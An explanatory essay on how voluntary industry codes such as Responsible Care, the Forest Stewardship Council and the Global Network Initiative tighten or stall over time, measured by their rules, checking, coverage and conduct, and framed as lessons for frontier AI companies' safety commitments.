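# How industry codes deepen or stagnate: Responsible Care, the Forest Stewardship Council, the Global Network Initiative and the lessons for frontier AI companies

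## What it means for an industry code to deepen

An industry code is a set of rules that companies adopt voluntarily and that a trade association or other private body administers. Some codes grow stricter over the years, while others survive for decades with weak rules, or with good rules but no checks on compliance. Responsible Care in the chemical industry, the Forest Stewardship Council in forestry, and the Global Network Initiative, which deals with the rights of internet users, all have long records. Their histories are relevant to artificial intelligence because developers of the most capable AI models have made similar, mostly voluntary safety promises since 2023.

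In the United States, Responsible Care is run by the American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' main trade association. Its duties, listed on the Council's *Responsible Care* page, apply to every member and to a group of partner companies. The chief executive commits the firm to guiding principles. The firm reports its environmental, health, safety and security performance, obtains a certificate for its management system, undergoes an outside audit and implements three codes on product safety, process safety and security. Associations in other countries run their own versions, some looser. Around 2000, according to *Voluntary Codes*, a volume on private governance, many of those associations did not make the programme a condition of membership.

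The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets the standards behind a label for wood and paper from responsibly managed forests. No single industry controls it. Its members, who number over 1,200, sit in an environmental, a social and an economic chamber. Each chamber holds a third of the votes, split equally between North and South, according to the FSC's *Governance* page. Membership is separate from certification, according to FSC US's *Governance* page, and the code binds the forest owners and wood-processing firms that seek a certificate. They must follow the FSC's Principles and Criteria, which cover, among other things, Indigenous peoples' rights and forests of high conservation value. Independent certifiers, not the FSC, decide who gets a certificate, as the FSC stressed in its *Company Response* (2026) to questions about suspended logging concessions.

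The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings together technology companies, civil society organisations, investors and academics. Its founding text, *The GNI Principles* (2008), covers government demands for user data or the removal of content. Member companies promise to respect their users' privacy and freedom of expression, and to work to protect both when a demand conflicts with international human rights standards. They also promise to obey local law, so the commitment is more about how a company handles a demand than about the outcome. An outside assessor examines each company every two or three years. GNI's board then decides, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, whether the company is "making good-faith efforts to implement the GNI Principles with improvement over time". The cycle that began in 2024 was due to cover fifteen companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

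### Four measures

A code deepens when it makes a lasting gain in at least one of four things: what the rules demand, how compliance is checked, how much of the industry the code covers, and how companies behave. It stagnates when it survives for a long time without any such gain.

Rules differ in kind as well as in severity. A management-system standard requires procedures for setting and reviewing goals but does not set a result, while a performance standard sets a result to reach or a practice to avoid. Responsible Care began as a management-system standard. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of its first years in the United States, the programme's pollution code required ongoing waste reduction without specifying how much. A firm could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

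Checking ranges from self-assessment to third-party verification by a body that is neither the company nor the association. In the 1990s each Responsible Care firm graded its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. GNI falls between the two. Its assessors come from outside, but a board that includes company representatives reaches the verdict. GNI's *Accountability, Policy & Learning Framework* also allows a company to withhold trade secrets and legally privileged material. The assessor is then expected to say how the gap affected the assessment.

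Coverage depends on what one counts. By 1996, 160 of the approximately 1,500 chemical companies in King and Lenox's sample, or roughly one in ten, participated in Responsible Care. These participants owned about a third of the facilities, and the association's members together produced most of the industry's output by volume. The FSC measures coverage in hectares and reported 171.4 million in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), 7.4 per cent more than a year earlier.

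Conduct is what companies do, as opposed to what the rules say. It includes their emissions, their accidents and the trees they fell. Of the four, it matters most to people outside the industry and is the hardest to measure. The best figures tend to come from outside the code. King and Lenox, for example, used the Toxic Release Inventory, the US government's register of factory emissions, which covers firms whether or not they belong to the association.

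A code can gain on one measure and lose on another. Suppose that paint makers with 60 per cent of their industry's output follow a code that tells them to reduce solvent emissions and lets each firm report on itself. The industry emits 1,000 tonnes a year, spread in proportion to output. The association now demands a 20 per cent cut and sends in auditors, and firms with a quarter of the members' output resign in protest. The rules and checking have improved, but coverage has dropped from 60 to 45 per cent. The remaining firms cut their 450 tonnes by a fifth, which saves 90. The firms that left let their 150 tonnes rise by a tenth, which adds 15, so the industry's emissions fall by 75 tonnes. If the same rules had driven out firms with half the members' output, and those firms had also let their emissions rise by a tenth, the net saving would have been only 30 tonnes.

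### Depth, and why compliance can mislead

Even a strict-sounding rule may require only what companies would have done anyway. Political scientists met this problem when studying treaties. By the mid-1990s, several scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties despite little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suggested instead that compliance may be high because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly sign those that require little of them.

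They use school orchestras as a comparison. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts and finds equally few in both, although her own district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that orchestras with less practice pick easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by the difference between what it requires of states and what they would have done without it. They consider a more ambitious measure, the share of all possible joint benefits that a treaty captures, too hard to estimate. Since nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, they propose estimating it from either the state of affairs at signing or a projection of the yearly trend before it, and admit that both methods are crude. The same definition can be applied to industry codes, with companies in place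 of states.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how much a code appears to achieve. Suppose an industry emits 1,000 tonnes a year and promises a 10 per cent cut over five years, when emissions were already on course to fall by 9 per cent. Measured from the day of signing, the promised cut is 100 tonnes. Measured against the trend, it is 10 tonnes, the difference between 910 and 900. Every firm can keep this promise, and the association can truthfully announce full compliance. If a second association demands a 25 per cent cut from firms on the same path and they each achieve 18 per cent, no firm has complied, yet emissions are 90 tonnes below the trend, nine times the first code's effect.

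A rule can become stricter over time and still lose depth. If the first association raises its target from 10 to 12 per cent for the next five years, but cheaper equipment would have brought its firms to 12 per cent anyway, the rule's depth falls to zero.

The chemical industry had a similar moving baseline. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Michael Lenox's view that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A fall in a member's emissions in those years was therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care worked. The better test is whether members improved faster than similar firms outside the code. King and Lenox recognise that this comparison can understate the code's benefits, because members may also improve outside firms by training their suppliers or raising what the public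 expects of everyone.

Downs and colleagues find that some well-known treaties were shallow. SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement, cut the number of launchers on each side but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, about what both sides had planned. They also cite work from the early 1990s suggesting that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases largely formalised cuts that polluters were ready to make voluntarily.

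Deeper commitments are harder to enforce because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. To sustain a 5 per cent reduction, each must threaten the other with two periods of retaliation. Even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't apply to paint or timber, but the pattern carries over, so a code that really deepens should need heavier penalties as it goes. World trade rules fit this pattern. When governments deepened them in the Uruguay Round of negotiations, they also removed the losing country's power to veto a ruling against itself.

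Downs and colleagues concede that cooperation can sometimes deepen without much enforcement, when new technology, prices or ideas make cheating less attractive. They also ask whether a regime must choose between many members and strict rules, the dilemma the paint makers faced, and conclude that the answer is unknown.

### Free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard

Companies write codes together largely because they share a reputation. Industry polls from around 1990, which King and Lenox cite, showed that people living more than a few miles from a chemical plant did not distinguish one chemical company from the industry as a whole. An accident at one firm therefore hurts them all, and firms that spend nothing on safety benefit from what others spend.

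Free riding means taking that shared benefit without contributing to it. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, points out that firms can enjoy many of the gains an association wins, such as those from lobbying, without joining. Free riding holds down coverage, but it does not always make a code fail, because a few large, well-known firms may have so much to lose that they bear the cost anyway. King and Lenox give Du Pont as an example.

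Adverse selection concerns who joins. Companies with something to hide gain the most from a respected badge, so they have a strong incentive to join an association that neither screens applicants nor expels members. But a membership full of heavy polluters does not prove bad motives, since those firms also have the most to learn from a code.

Moral hazard concerns what firms do after they join a code. Membership works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident the firm can tell a court or the newspapers that it followed accepted practice. This protection gives the firm less reason to spend on safety, and if outsiders cannot see what it does, it may keep up the paperwork but stop doing what the rules require.

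Adverse selection appears in how a firm compares with its rivals when it joins a code, and moral hazard in how the firm changes afterwards. A code's members could pollute more than outsiders and still be improving faster because of the code, so simply comparing averages can make an effective code look ineffective.

King and Lenox also give reasons for optimism. Members can shame a laggard in front of other chief executives at association meetings, a code can change what managers regard as normal, and members can swap techniques that save money and reduce waste. None of this requires a formal penalty, which matters because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

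### A circular question

Stronger checking is part of what it means for a code to deepen. Outside auditing is also often used to explain why some codes deepen, but a code that brings in auditors has stronger checking by definition, so the explanation can't be tested. Compulsory membership raises a similar problem because it widens coverage, which is also part of deepening.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King, co-author of the Responsible Care study, lists third-party checks among the features of more successful programmes. He also names third-party verification among the reforms that the chemical industry adopted after his research criticised it, and reports signs of better results since. The improvement may well be real, but the association also changed the programme's leadership and designed a system of discipline in the same response,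 so it could owe as much to either of those as to the auditors.

Two precautions help to separate cause from effect. The first is to establish the order of events. Auditing can explain only the gains that followed it, so auditors hired to check rules that an association had already tightened did not cause the tightening. The second is to judge firms' conduct on figures that would exist without the audits, because when auditors find fewer violations in their fifth year than in their first, the firms may have improved or may have become better at preparing for audits.

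Even if auditors arrive before a clean-up, they may not have caused it, because a scandal can bring about both. Comparison with similar firms outside the code is then the best available evidence, and its quality varies a lot between the three codes. For chemicals, there is the government's emissions register. GNI aggregates the cases in its public assessment reports and anonymises most of them to protect confidentiality, so the public record of conduct is thin.

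## How the chemical industry's Responsible Care changed

Responsible Care began in Canada. In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association, whose members made most of the country's chemicals, adopted a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions. According to the chapter on the programme in *Voluntary Codes*, a dozen companies signed it in 1983, after people better understood the scale of the contamination at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on a chemical dump. When the association asked its other members to sign, several hesitated because their lawyers feared that, after an accident, a judge might use the statement to decide whether the company had been careful enough.

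In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. A Canadian poll that year also found wide distrust of the industry, and the federal government was reviewing its law on toxic substances. The disaster finally persuaded the association to require members to commit to the statement and to ask companies to audit the safety of their plants.

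The association then turned the statement into rules. Six task forces of company specialists each drafted a code for one part of a chemical's life, from research to hazardous waste. They took the drafts to a National Advisory Panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, who included environmental and labour advocates. A typical code went through six or seven drafts. The finished codes had 152 elements, and new members had three years to implement them all. The association doubled its fees to pay for the programme.

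Outside pressure made a code likely, but it does not explain why the first one appeared in Canada, since chemical companies in other industrial countries faced the same distrust and Love Canal and Bhopal both happened elsewhere. *Voluntary Codes* credits Canada's early start mainly to a few chief executives of large companies and to the association's president, Jean Bélanger, a former civil servant.

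### The American version

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Canadian idea on 31 October 1988, according to a 2006 history by Debra Phillips, who ran Responsible Care at the Council. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, dates the board's vote to make the programme a condition of membership to 1989. The main motive was reputation. In a 1987 survey, the association's members named the public's poor opinion of the industry as their biggest or second-biggest problem. Nash points out that chemical makers sell mostly to other manufacturers, so people heard about the accidents but seldom connected the industry with the household goods that depended on it.

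The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with over 100 practices in total across the codes. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), distribution, employee health and safety, and product stewardship, which extends a company's responsibility to what suppliers and customers do with its chemicals.

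At first, companies had no deadline for putting the practices into effect. Only a consultant hired by the association to add up the yearly self-assessment scores knew how any one company was doing.

### Small steps in the 1990s

The association tightened the programme several times before the 2002 overhaul. In 1994, by Nash's account, it introduced an optional review called management systems verification. A consultancy, Verrico Associates, led teams of chemical managers and outsiders, which had to include someone from the local community. Each team questioned panels of managers, talked to employees around the plant, and interviewed neighbours, suppliers and distributors. It checked, for example, that the company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

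In 1996 the board set a deadline of 31 December 1999 for all members to implement every practice. It also decided to give its Responsible Care committee the names of lagging companies, and the committee's members and staff then urged those companies to do more. From 1998 each company had to set itself at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of the codes and circulate the ranking among them.

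At first only a single consultant had known which companies were lagging. Later a board committee knew, and then all the members, but the public still saw only the goals that companies chose for themselves. The reviews also remained optional. About half of the members had gone through one by July 2000, and Phillips puts the eventual share at more than 60 per cent.

### Why the Council overhauled the code in 2002

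In 2002 the Council's board replaced the optional reviews with compulsory certification by outside auditors, at headquarters and at individual plants. It also required companies to adopt an integrated management system covering all parts of Responsible Care and to report performance data, which the Council would publish for each company and for the industry as a whole. That year, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council also added a compulsory security code.

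One reason Phillips gives for the overhaul is that the law had caught up with the code. In 1988, she writes, 87 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond what regulation required, and by 2002 only 25 per cent did. She does not explain how the Council arrived at these shares, so they are best read as an insider's estimate. If they are roughly right, the code lost most of its depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, while its checks were improving.

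But falling behind the law does not explain why the Council chose auditors, since it could have written stricter rules and kept the self-assessments. Phillips's other reasons explain the choice better. Outsiders gave the programme little recognition and were calling for independent oversight. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and the codes fitted poorly with how companies ran their businesses.

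King links the reforms to critical research that Phillips does not mention. But King and Lenox's finding that members cut their toxic releases no faster than comparable companies outside the code may well have contributed to the calls for oversight she describes.

Phillips does not list members' loss of interest as a reason either, but there are signs of it. In 1995 a survey by the association found that 35 per cent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was, and more than a third of members never volunteered for a review. These figures may also mean that many companies had never been very interested.

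Customers were pushing in the same direction. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to hold certificates under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. The Council's staff tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was at least equivalent, but according to Nash, Ford doubted the Council's reviews and insisted on an independent audit. An Alberta court had already ordered Prospec Chemicals to obtain an ISO 14001 certificate as part of a settlement in 1996, even though the company had applied to join the Canadian association and would have come under Responsible Care.

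Members argued hard over the change. Some thought it would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, and others said nobody had shown that management systems improved performance. The industry was in a downturn, and companies already had plenty of audits. No other national Responsible Care association had gone so far, but the American chemical distributors' association, whose code drew on Responsible Care, had voted in 1998 to require on-site audits by an outside firm.

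The Council published its new specification in August 2003. In a September 2004 trade magazine column, *Caring about responsible care*, Basta (2004) expected the new system to take effect at the start of 2005. The first round of audits was due by the end of 2007. Phillips reports that by 2006 more than 50 company headquarters and about 100 plants had certificates, and that the Council expected about 300 plants to have them by the end of 2007.

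Membership fell over the same period, from 191 companies in 2000 to just over 120 in 2006. Mergers and the downturn could explain some of the fall, so it does not prove that audits drove companies away. The remaining members still held about 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity.

### How certification works

A company first chooses between two specifications. One is the Responsible Care Management System (RCMS), which the Council wrote for its own programme. The other, RC14001, takes the full text of ISO 14001 and adds health, safety, security and Responsible Care wherever the standard refers to the environment. It also contains 27 more requirements, such as assessing the risks of transport routes and finding out whether customers can handle a product safely.

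RC14001 exists because some members faced two overlapping audits, one for their association and one for their customers. A single RC14001 audit earns both certificates, according to Daniel Roczniak, who managed certification at the Council. RCMS suits companies whose customers do not ask for ISO 14001. In the early years, most headquarters chose RCMS, while plants split about evenly between the two.

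The company then hires an auditing firm. For RCMS, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body that oversees certifiers, approves the firms and monitors their work. SAI Global's *Sector Specific Scheme Requirements* (2018), a guide for its clients, sets out the stages of the audit. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents, judges whether the company is ready and plans the rest of the audit. In the second, a team visits to check whether the system operates as the documents describe. The team examines records, watches people at work and interviews employees, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*.

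The auditors record each failure to meet a requirement. Certifiers distinguish major failures, such as a required procedure that is missing or has broken down completely, from minor ones that do not threaten the system as a whole. The company has to correct the problems, and other staff at the auditing firm review the file before the firm issues a certificate.

Auditors do not visit every plant. The Council sets a minimum sample of American sites for each member, and a company whose sample has been audited has met its duty for that three-year cycle. Sites that were not visited get no recognition. RC14001 certificates, like those for ISO 14001, require surveillance audits at least once a year. Under RCMS, a company can decline surveillance audits and receive a statement that its system conformed on the day of issue. In either case, the company must repeat the whole process in the next cycle.

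A company that misses its audit deadline faces what the Council calls its governance process. The audit report goes to the company, which decides who else may read it, according to the procedures of SRI Quality System Registrar, one of the certifiers. This has changed little since the 1990s. Local people now have a somewhat weaker role, because the old review teams had to include a member of the community. In the new system, Roczniak writes, the Council "strongly encouraged" companies to include the public, and several had invited residents to observe.

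Both specifications are management-system standards. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) requires a company to identify its hazards, rank its risks, and set its own goals, with deadlines, responsibilities and resources for each. The company must then measure its performance, investigate incidents and have senior managers review the system. The specification sets no limit on emissions or accidents. If one plant aims to cut its spills by 2 per cent in three years and another by 20 per cent, both can be certified as long as they follow the required steps, and the specification gives the auditor no benchmark for calling the first target too low.

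### Canada and the weaker versions

Around 2000 the Canadian programme was ahead of the American one on checking companies' compliance, but behind it on public goals. From 1994 Canadian companies had to undergo an outside review, partly because members of the National Advisory Panel had criticised the association's reliance on self-reporting. That year the association had announced that companies with at least three years' membership had implemented about 98 per cent of the code elements, a figure based entirely on the companies' own reports.

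| | Canada, around 2000 | United States, around 2000 | United States, since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of membership | Yes, from 1984 | Yes, from 1988 or 1989 | Yes |
| Who checks | Industry experts, a member of the advisory panel and someone from the local community | A consultancy with chemical managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community | An approved auditing firm |
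| Is the check compulsory? | Yes, every three years | No | Yes, every three years |
| Public performance goals | Not required | At least one per company | Companies set goals and report data for publication |

The Canadian review teams looked at whether a company had sound reasons for its practices but did not measure its results, and they were not licensed auditors. Members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, nevertheless fell by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew, partly because of government programmes and legal limits. Association members and outsiders interviewed for *Voluntary Codes* agreed that Responsible Care had helped to spread the cuts to all members instead of a few leaders. Their opinion was informed, but it did not rest on a comparison with companies outside the code.

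Elsewhere the programme was often weaker. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some version of it, but many developing countries' versions had no audits or other verification. Some national associations were ahead in other ways. Those in Britain and France adopted an index, devised by the French company Rhône-Poulenc, that could combine each plant's figures into one measure of a company's environmental performance.

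The International Council of Chemical Associations coordinates the national programmes under a shared charter. According to an undated brochure from BSI, a certification company, 57 associations take part, in more than 60 economies. National versions differ so much that this number is a poor guide to how strict the code is.

### Responsible Care in 2025 and 2026

The Council has revised its specification several times without changing its basic form. A 2008 revision addressed concerns about product safety, and one in 2013 brought energy efficiency and waste into planning. The Council published the latest editions of both specifications on 1 March 2023 and gave companies until 1 March 2025 to switch, according to ABS Group's *Revisions to International Standards*. The main change that DQS, another certifier, describes is new clauses on leadership. Certification remains compulsory, and the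 accreditation board approved another auditing firm in August 2025. The Council's chief executive, Chris Jahn, told the trade publication 3E that it also wants to make more use of AI in audits.

More than 250 companies now take part, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification* page. The figure includes both members and partner firms such as hauliers and warehouse operators. The Canadian programme is also still running and turned 40 in 2025.

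The American Chemistry Council's recent figures mostly show improvement. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses has fallen since 2017 by 26 per cent among employees and 11 per cent among contractors. Tier 1 process safety events, the most serious class of leaks, fires and explosions, fell by 24 per cent. The Council rates 88 per cent of these events as low in severity, scoring 0 to 3 on a scale that runs to 135.

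Not every measure has improved steadily. Tier 1 events rose by 0.5 per cent from 2022 to 2023, and the Council called 2023 a "banner year" for the programme.

The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports a 14 per cent fall since 2017 in greenhouse gas intensity, meaning emissions relative to output. This doesn't show that total emissions fell. If output grew by 20 per cent over the same period, they would have risen by about 3 per cent. The report's figures for sulphur oxides, down 39 per cent, and nitrogen oxides, down 15 per cent, also measure intensity. A year earlier, 3E had reported the Council's results for both as falls in emissions, so readers can't safely compare the two sets of figures.

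3E also reports that the Council's members are three times safer than chemical companies outside it. The gap could be due as much to the kind of company that joins and stays as to the programme.

The American Chemistry Council counts more than 2,000 third-party audits at members' facilities since 2004, and its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists nearly 1,200 facilities as subject to them. That is roughly 270 audits in each three-year cycle, which would cover less than a quarter of today's sites. At this rate, outside auditors would visit the average plant about once every 13 years, though the number of sites has probably changed since 2004 and auditors may return to some more often than others.

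## How the Forest Stewardship Council changed

Campaigners and timber traders created the FSC, whereas Responsible Care came from an industry association. In the late 1980s, environmental groups were calling for boycotts of tropical timber, and shops had begun to label their wood as sustainable. Very little tropical wood could have deserved the label. A survey for the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), an intergovernmental body of countries that produce or import tropical timber, found only about 200,000 hectares of its members' rainforests managed for a lasting supply of timber, according to *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2005). Timothy Synnott, a forester, wrote a chapter of the survey and later became the FSC's first executive director.

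In 1989 Friends of the Earth in Britain proposed that the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO) study a way to identify well-managed forests and label their timber. Malaysia objected, with support from Indonesia and Cameroon, and the British delegation removed certification and labelling from the proposal's stated aims. Campaigners concluded that they would have to build their own certification scheme.

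Seventeen people, all but three of them based in North America, sketched the FSC in San Francisco in April 1991, and a larger meeting in Washington elected an interim board in March 1992. Accounts of the FSC often start later, with the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, where governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Kern (2004) argues in *Global governance through transnational network organizations* that the FSC filled the gap this left. Rio's failure explains why so many groups then supported the FSC better than it explains where the idea came from.

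The organisers invited 134 people to a founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993. Some campaigners immediately refused to share decisions with anyone who made money from timber, including B&Q, a British chain of home-improvement shops with a representative on the interim board. The objectors lost support when indigenous representatives from Brazil and Papua New Guinea turned out not to oppose all logging in tropical forests. Those who still objected abstained.

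The board had planned a foundation without members because its lawyer warned that general assemblies would be expensive and might upset the balance of interests. It dropped the plan when it realised that the participants would not accept an organisation in which they had no future vote. The chambers guarded against capture by fixing companies' combined share of the votes, however many joined.

At first business held 25 per cent of the votes and a joint social and environmental chamber held 75 per cent. The joint chamber split in 1996, and the business, social and environmental chambers have each held a third of the votes since. This gave business more influence over the rules, though it still cannot outvote the other two chambers combined. Business had only two of the nine board seats until the 2002 General Assembly voted for an equal split.

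The Austrian government paid for the first office of the FSC, which many people describe as an alternative to governments. In 1992 Austria passed a law requiring labels on imported tropical timber and raised its tariffs on the timber by 70 per cent. After Indonesia and Malaysia protested under world trade rules, Austria cancelled the tariff increase and made the labels voluntary. The Austrian branch of the conservation group WWF then persuaded the government to give the FSC part of the unused budget.

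### From a principle to a label

The fixed shares give some members' votes more weight than others'. In April 2002, according to Kern, 46 per cent of the FSC's 541 members belonged to the economic chamber and 18 per cent to the social chamber, so the average social member's vote counted for about two and a half times as much as the average economic member's. North and South also have fixed shares, and members from poorer countries held half the votes in 2001 although they made up 27 per cent of the membership.

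Members elect the board and vote on motions to change the rules. Before the General Assembly in Panama City in October 2025, they debated 49 motions. They voted on 36 and passed 16.

The FSC's rules start with ten principles, each divided into criteria. Each country's standard adds indicators, the specific points that an auditor checks. For example, one Brazilian indicator under Principle 6, on the environment, requires a company to have programmes for restoring degraded land inside the certified forest. National working groups, with the same three chambers, draft the indicators, and the international FSC approves them. Sweden's standard was the first, in 1997. Where a country has no standard, the certifier adapts the international rules.

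Some of the rules are performance standards, such as the ban on genetically modified trees. Others don't require a specific result. For example, a Brazilian indicator requires that workers and neighbours be informed about the importance of forest management, without specifying how.

Perspective, a series of policy briefs from the French research centre CIRAD, described the certification procedure in 2019. The first audit covers the whole standard and includes a visit to the forest. A company with a major failure cannot get a certificate, but one with minor failures can, if it corrects them within a year. A minor failure left uncorrected becomes a major one, and a company with five or more major failures can lose its certificate. The certificate lasts five years, with a lighter audit every year.

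The auditing business is older than the FSC. The Rainforest Alliance, an American campaign group, announced in 1990 that teak plantations in Java were well managed, and other certifiers soon followed. Synnott and his colleague Matthew Wenban Smith spent much of 1995 inspecting the certifiers' work, and in February 1996 the FSC accredited the first four. In 2006 it founded a separate company, now called Assurance Services International (ASI), to supervise them.

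For a table to carry the FSC label, the companies that trade or process its wood on the way to the shop need chain-of-custody certificates, in addition to the forest's own certificate. A chain-of-custody certificate shows that a company keeps certified wood apart from other wood or accounts for the mixture. At the end of 2025 there were 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates and 1,678 forest certificates, according to the Forest Stewardship Council.

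Auditors examine one company at a time, so they can miss false claims. If a trader buys 100 cubic metres of certified timber and sells 150 as certified, the customers' papers look correct, and the extra 50 show up only when somebody compares the customers' records with the supplier's. The FSC makes such comparisons for supply chains it considers high-risk. In 2025 it launched FSC Trace, a digital record of transactions, and members voted to evaluate whether every certificate holder should have to use a system that tracks volumes.

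### Which changes tightened the rules

In the late 1990s the FSC loosened its rules to let companies label products that mixed certified wood with other wood, which made the label practical for paper mills that buy from hundreds of forests. It later tightened this rule by requiring companies to screen the uncertified wood for illegal logging and other problems.

In 2012 members approved a major revision of the principles. The number of criteria rose from 56 to 70, and workers' rights became a separate principle. This appeared to tighten the standard, although adding criteria does not always make a standard stricter.

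The international generic indicators of 2015 tightened the standard by making it more uniform. National groups had written their own indicators with little common guidance, but now they had to start from a shared list and justify their changes to it.

Perspective showed that this was necessary because between 10 and 30 per cent of the indicators in the older standards of seven countries were so broad or vague that two auditors could look at the same forest and reach opposite verdicts. One of the researchers had worked as an FSC auditor since 2005.

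They also read 516 audit reports on 78 companies, only seven of which reduced their minor failures every year. In Gabon and Cameroon, companies repeatedly failed the indicator on the health of workers and their families, but for a new reason each year, such as the food cooperative one year and the drinking water another, and they kept their certificates. These findings concern standards in use until 2017, so they don't show whether the generic indicators solved the problem.

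The changes were also slow to take effect in forests. In 2019, seven years after the vote on the principles, more than 80 countries were still adapting their national standards. The FSC began its next review of the principles in 2025.

The FSC also tightened its code by extending it to land that its auditors do not visit. Under the original rules, a company could earn a certificate for one well-run forest while it cleared others. The FSC's policy for association, adopted in 2009, allows it to cut ties with a company involved in illegal logging, serious human rights abuses or large-scale forest clearance anywhere in its business. It had already cut ties with Asia Pulp & Paper in 2007, and another Indonesian paper producer, APRIL, withdrew its certificates in 2013 while the FSC was considering a complaint against it.

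The Forest Stewardship Council loosened its rule on cleared forests for some companies and tightened it for others. The original standard normally refused to certify plantations on land that companies had cleared of natural forest after November 1994, except where the owner had no part in the clearing. In 2022 members voted to move the cut-off date to the end of 2020. A company that replaced natural forest with acacia trees in 2005 can now qualify if it first makes up for the damage. A company that bought the land later must now repair some of the harm to qualify. A company that clears natural forest today still cannot qualify.

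The argument for the new date is that under the old one, the company with the acacia plantation could never earn a certificate, so it had no reason to restore anything. The risk is that companies clearing forest now will expect the FSC to move the date again.

The FSC's Remedy Framework, in force since 2023, sets out how companies must make up for past harm, both to forests and to people who lost land or livelihoods. Companies that the FSC has cut ties with must follow it to return. The framework tightened the terms for returning, which the FSC had previously negotiated case by case, but it also allowed the return of companies that some campaigners wanted to exclude permanently. At a forum in Jakarta in June 2025, communities affected by deforestation and other participants urged the FSC to speed up the process and apply it more widely.

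The FSC's effort to protect intact forest landscapes, large areas with almost no roads or logging, shows how a strict rule can stall. Members voted in 2014 to protect most of these areas inside certified forests. The FSC then tested local versions of the rule in Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of Congo. After a further motion in 2025, FSC staff proposed a new approach because repeating the pilot process for every landscape would have been too much work for national groups.

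Outside researchers have found that whether FSC standards became stricter also varied by country. A 2020 study found that the American standard became more prescriptive between 2008 and 2016, while earlier research in Cameroon found standards becoming less strict. *Seeing the trees for the forest* (Depoorter and Marx, 2022) cites both studies and examines whether stricter rules reduced the FSC's coverage. In the United States, the certified area did not fall as the rules tightened. This is only one country, but it counts against the idea that making a code stricter must reduce its coverage.

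### Coverage: fast growth, then a plateau

Depoorter and Marx reconstructed the history of the certified area from old web pages, FSC reports and a spreadsheet supplied by the FSC. The area grew from 21 million hectares in 2000 to about 200 million in 2019. Growth averaged 18 per cent a year until 2013 and 1.7 per cent a year afterwards, with falls in 2015 and 2019. These rates imply that the area had already reached about 180 million hectares by 2013.

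The number of countries with FSC-certified forests peaked at 87 in 2010 and fell to 80 by 2019. Rich countries held 85 per cent of the certified area in the early 2000s. By 2019 the share held by upper-middle-income countries had risen to 42 per cent, but all poorer countries together held barely 4 per cent. In the poorest group, FSC certification covered 0.02 per cent of the forest. Owners there often lack the money and skills to meet the standard, and they have to change more to meet it because their national laws require less.

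The plateau hides very different national histories.

| Country | What happened to the certified area | Reasons that Depoorter and Marx suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Poland and ten others | Flat or growing slowly | Between 45 and 100 per cent of the forest already had a certificate |
| Canada and the United States | Flat since 2015, at a third of the world total | A rival label in Canada, and American exporters' reliance on the Chinese market |
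| Viet Nam | Rose from about 15,000 hectares in 2011 to more than 200,000 in 2019 | A government grant of about $4.30 a hectare |
| South Korea | Fell from almost 400,000 hectares to about 36,000 in 2018 and 2019 | Six of the eight certified managers left, mostly for a rival label |
| China | Fell from 3.4 million hectares in 2014 to about 1 million | Large owners left, possibly for a rival label |
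| Bolivia | Fell from 3.5 per cent of the forest in 2007 to about 1 per cent in 2019 | Weaker enforcement of forest law and lower Western demand after the 2008 financial crisis |

Governments were involved in most of these cases, as sponsors, forest owners or regulators. The explanations are plausible, but they rest on a few chosen countries and mostly on events that happened at about the same time. In South Korea, for instance, Depoorter and Marx suggest that the rival label lobbied the government, but they have no direct evidence.

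A smaller certified area can also mean that the audits are working. In Kenya, Madagascar, Morocco and Zimbabwe, certificates seem to have lapsed because forest managers did not correct major failures. If certifiers had ignored those failures, the certified area would have been larger, but the code would have been weaker.

The area of FSC-certified forest began growing again after 2019 and reached 226 million hectares by mid-2021. Russia accounted for 13 million of the 26 million hectares added since 2019. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the FSC suspended all certificates for trading wood from Russia and Belarus. Forest owners there could keep their forest certificates but could not sell the timber as certified, so they had little commercial reason to keep them.

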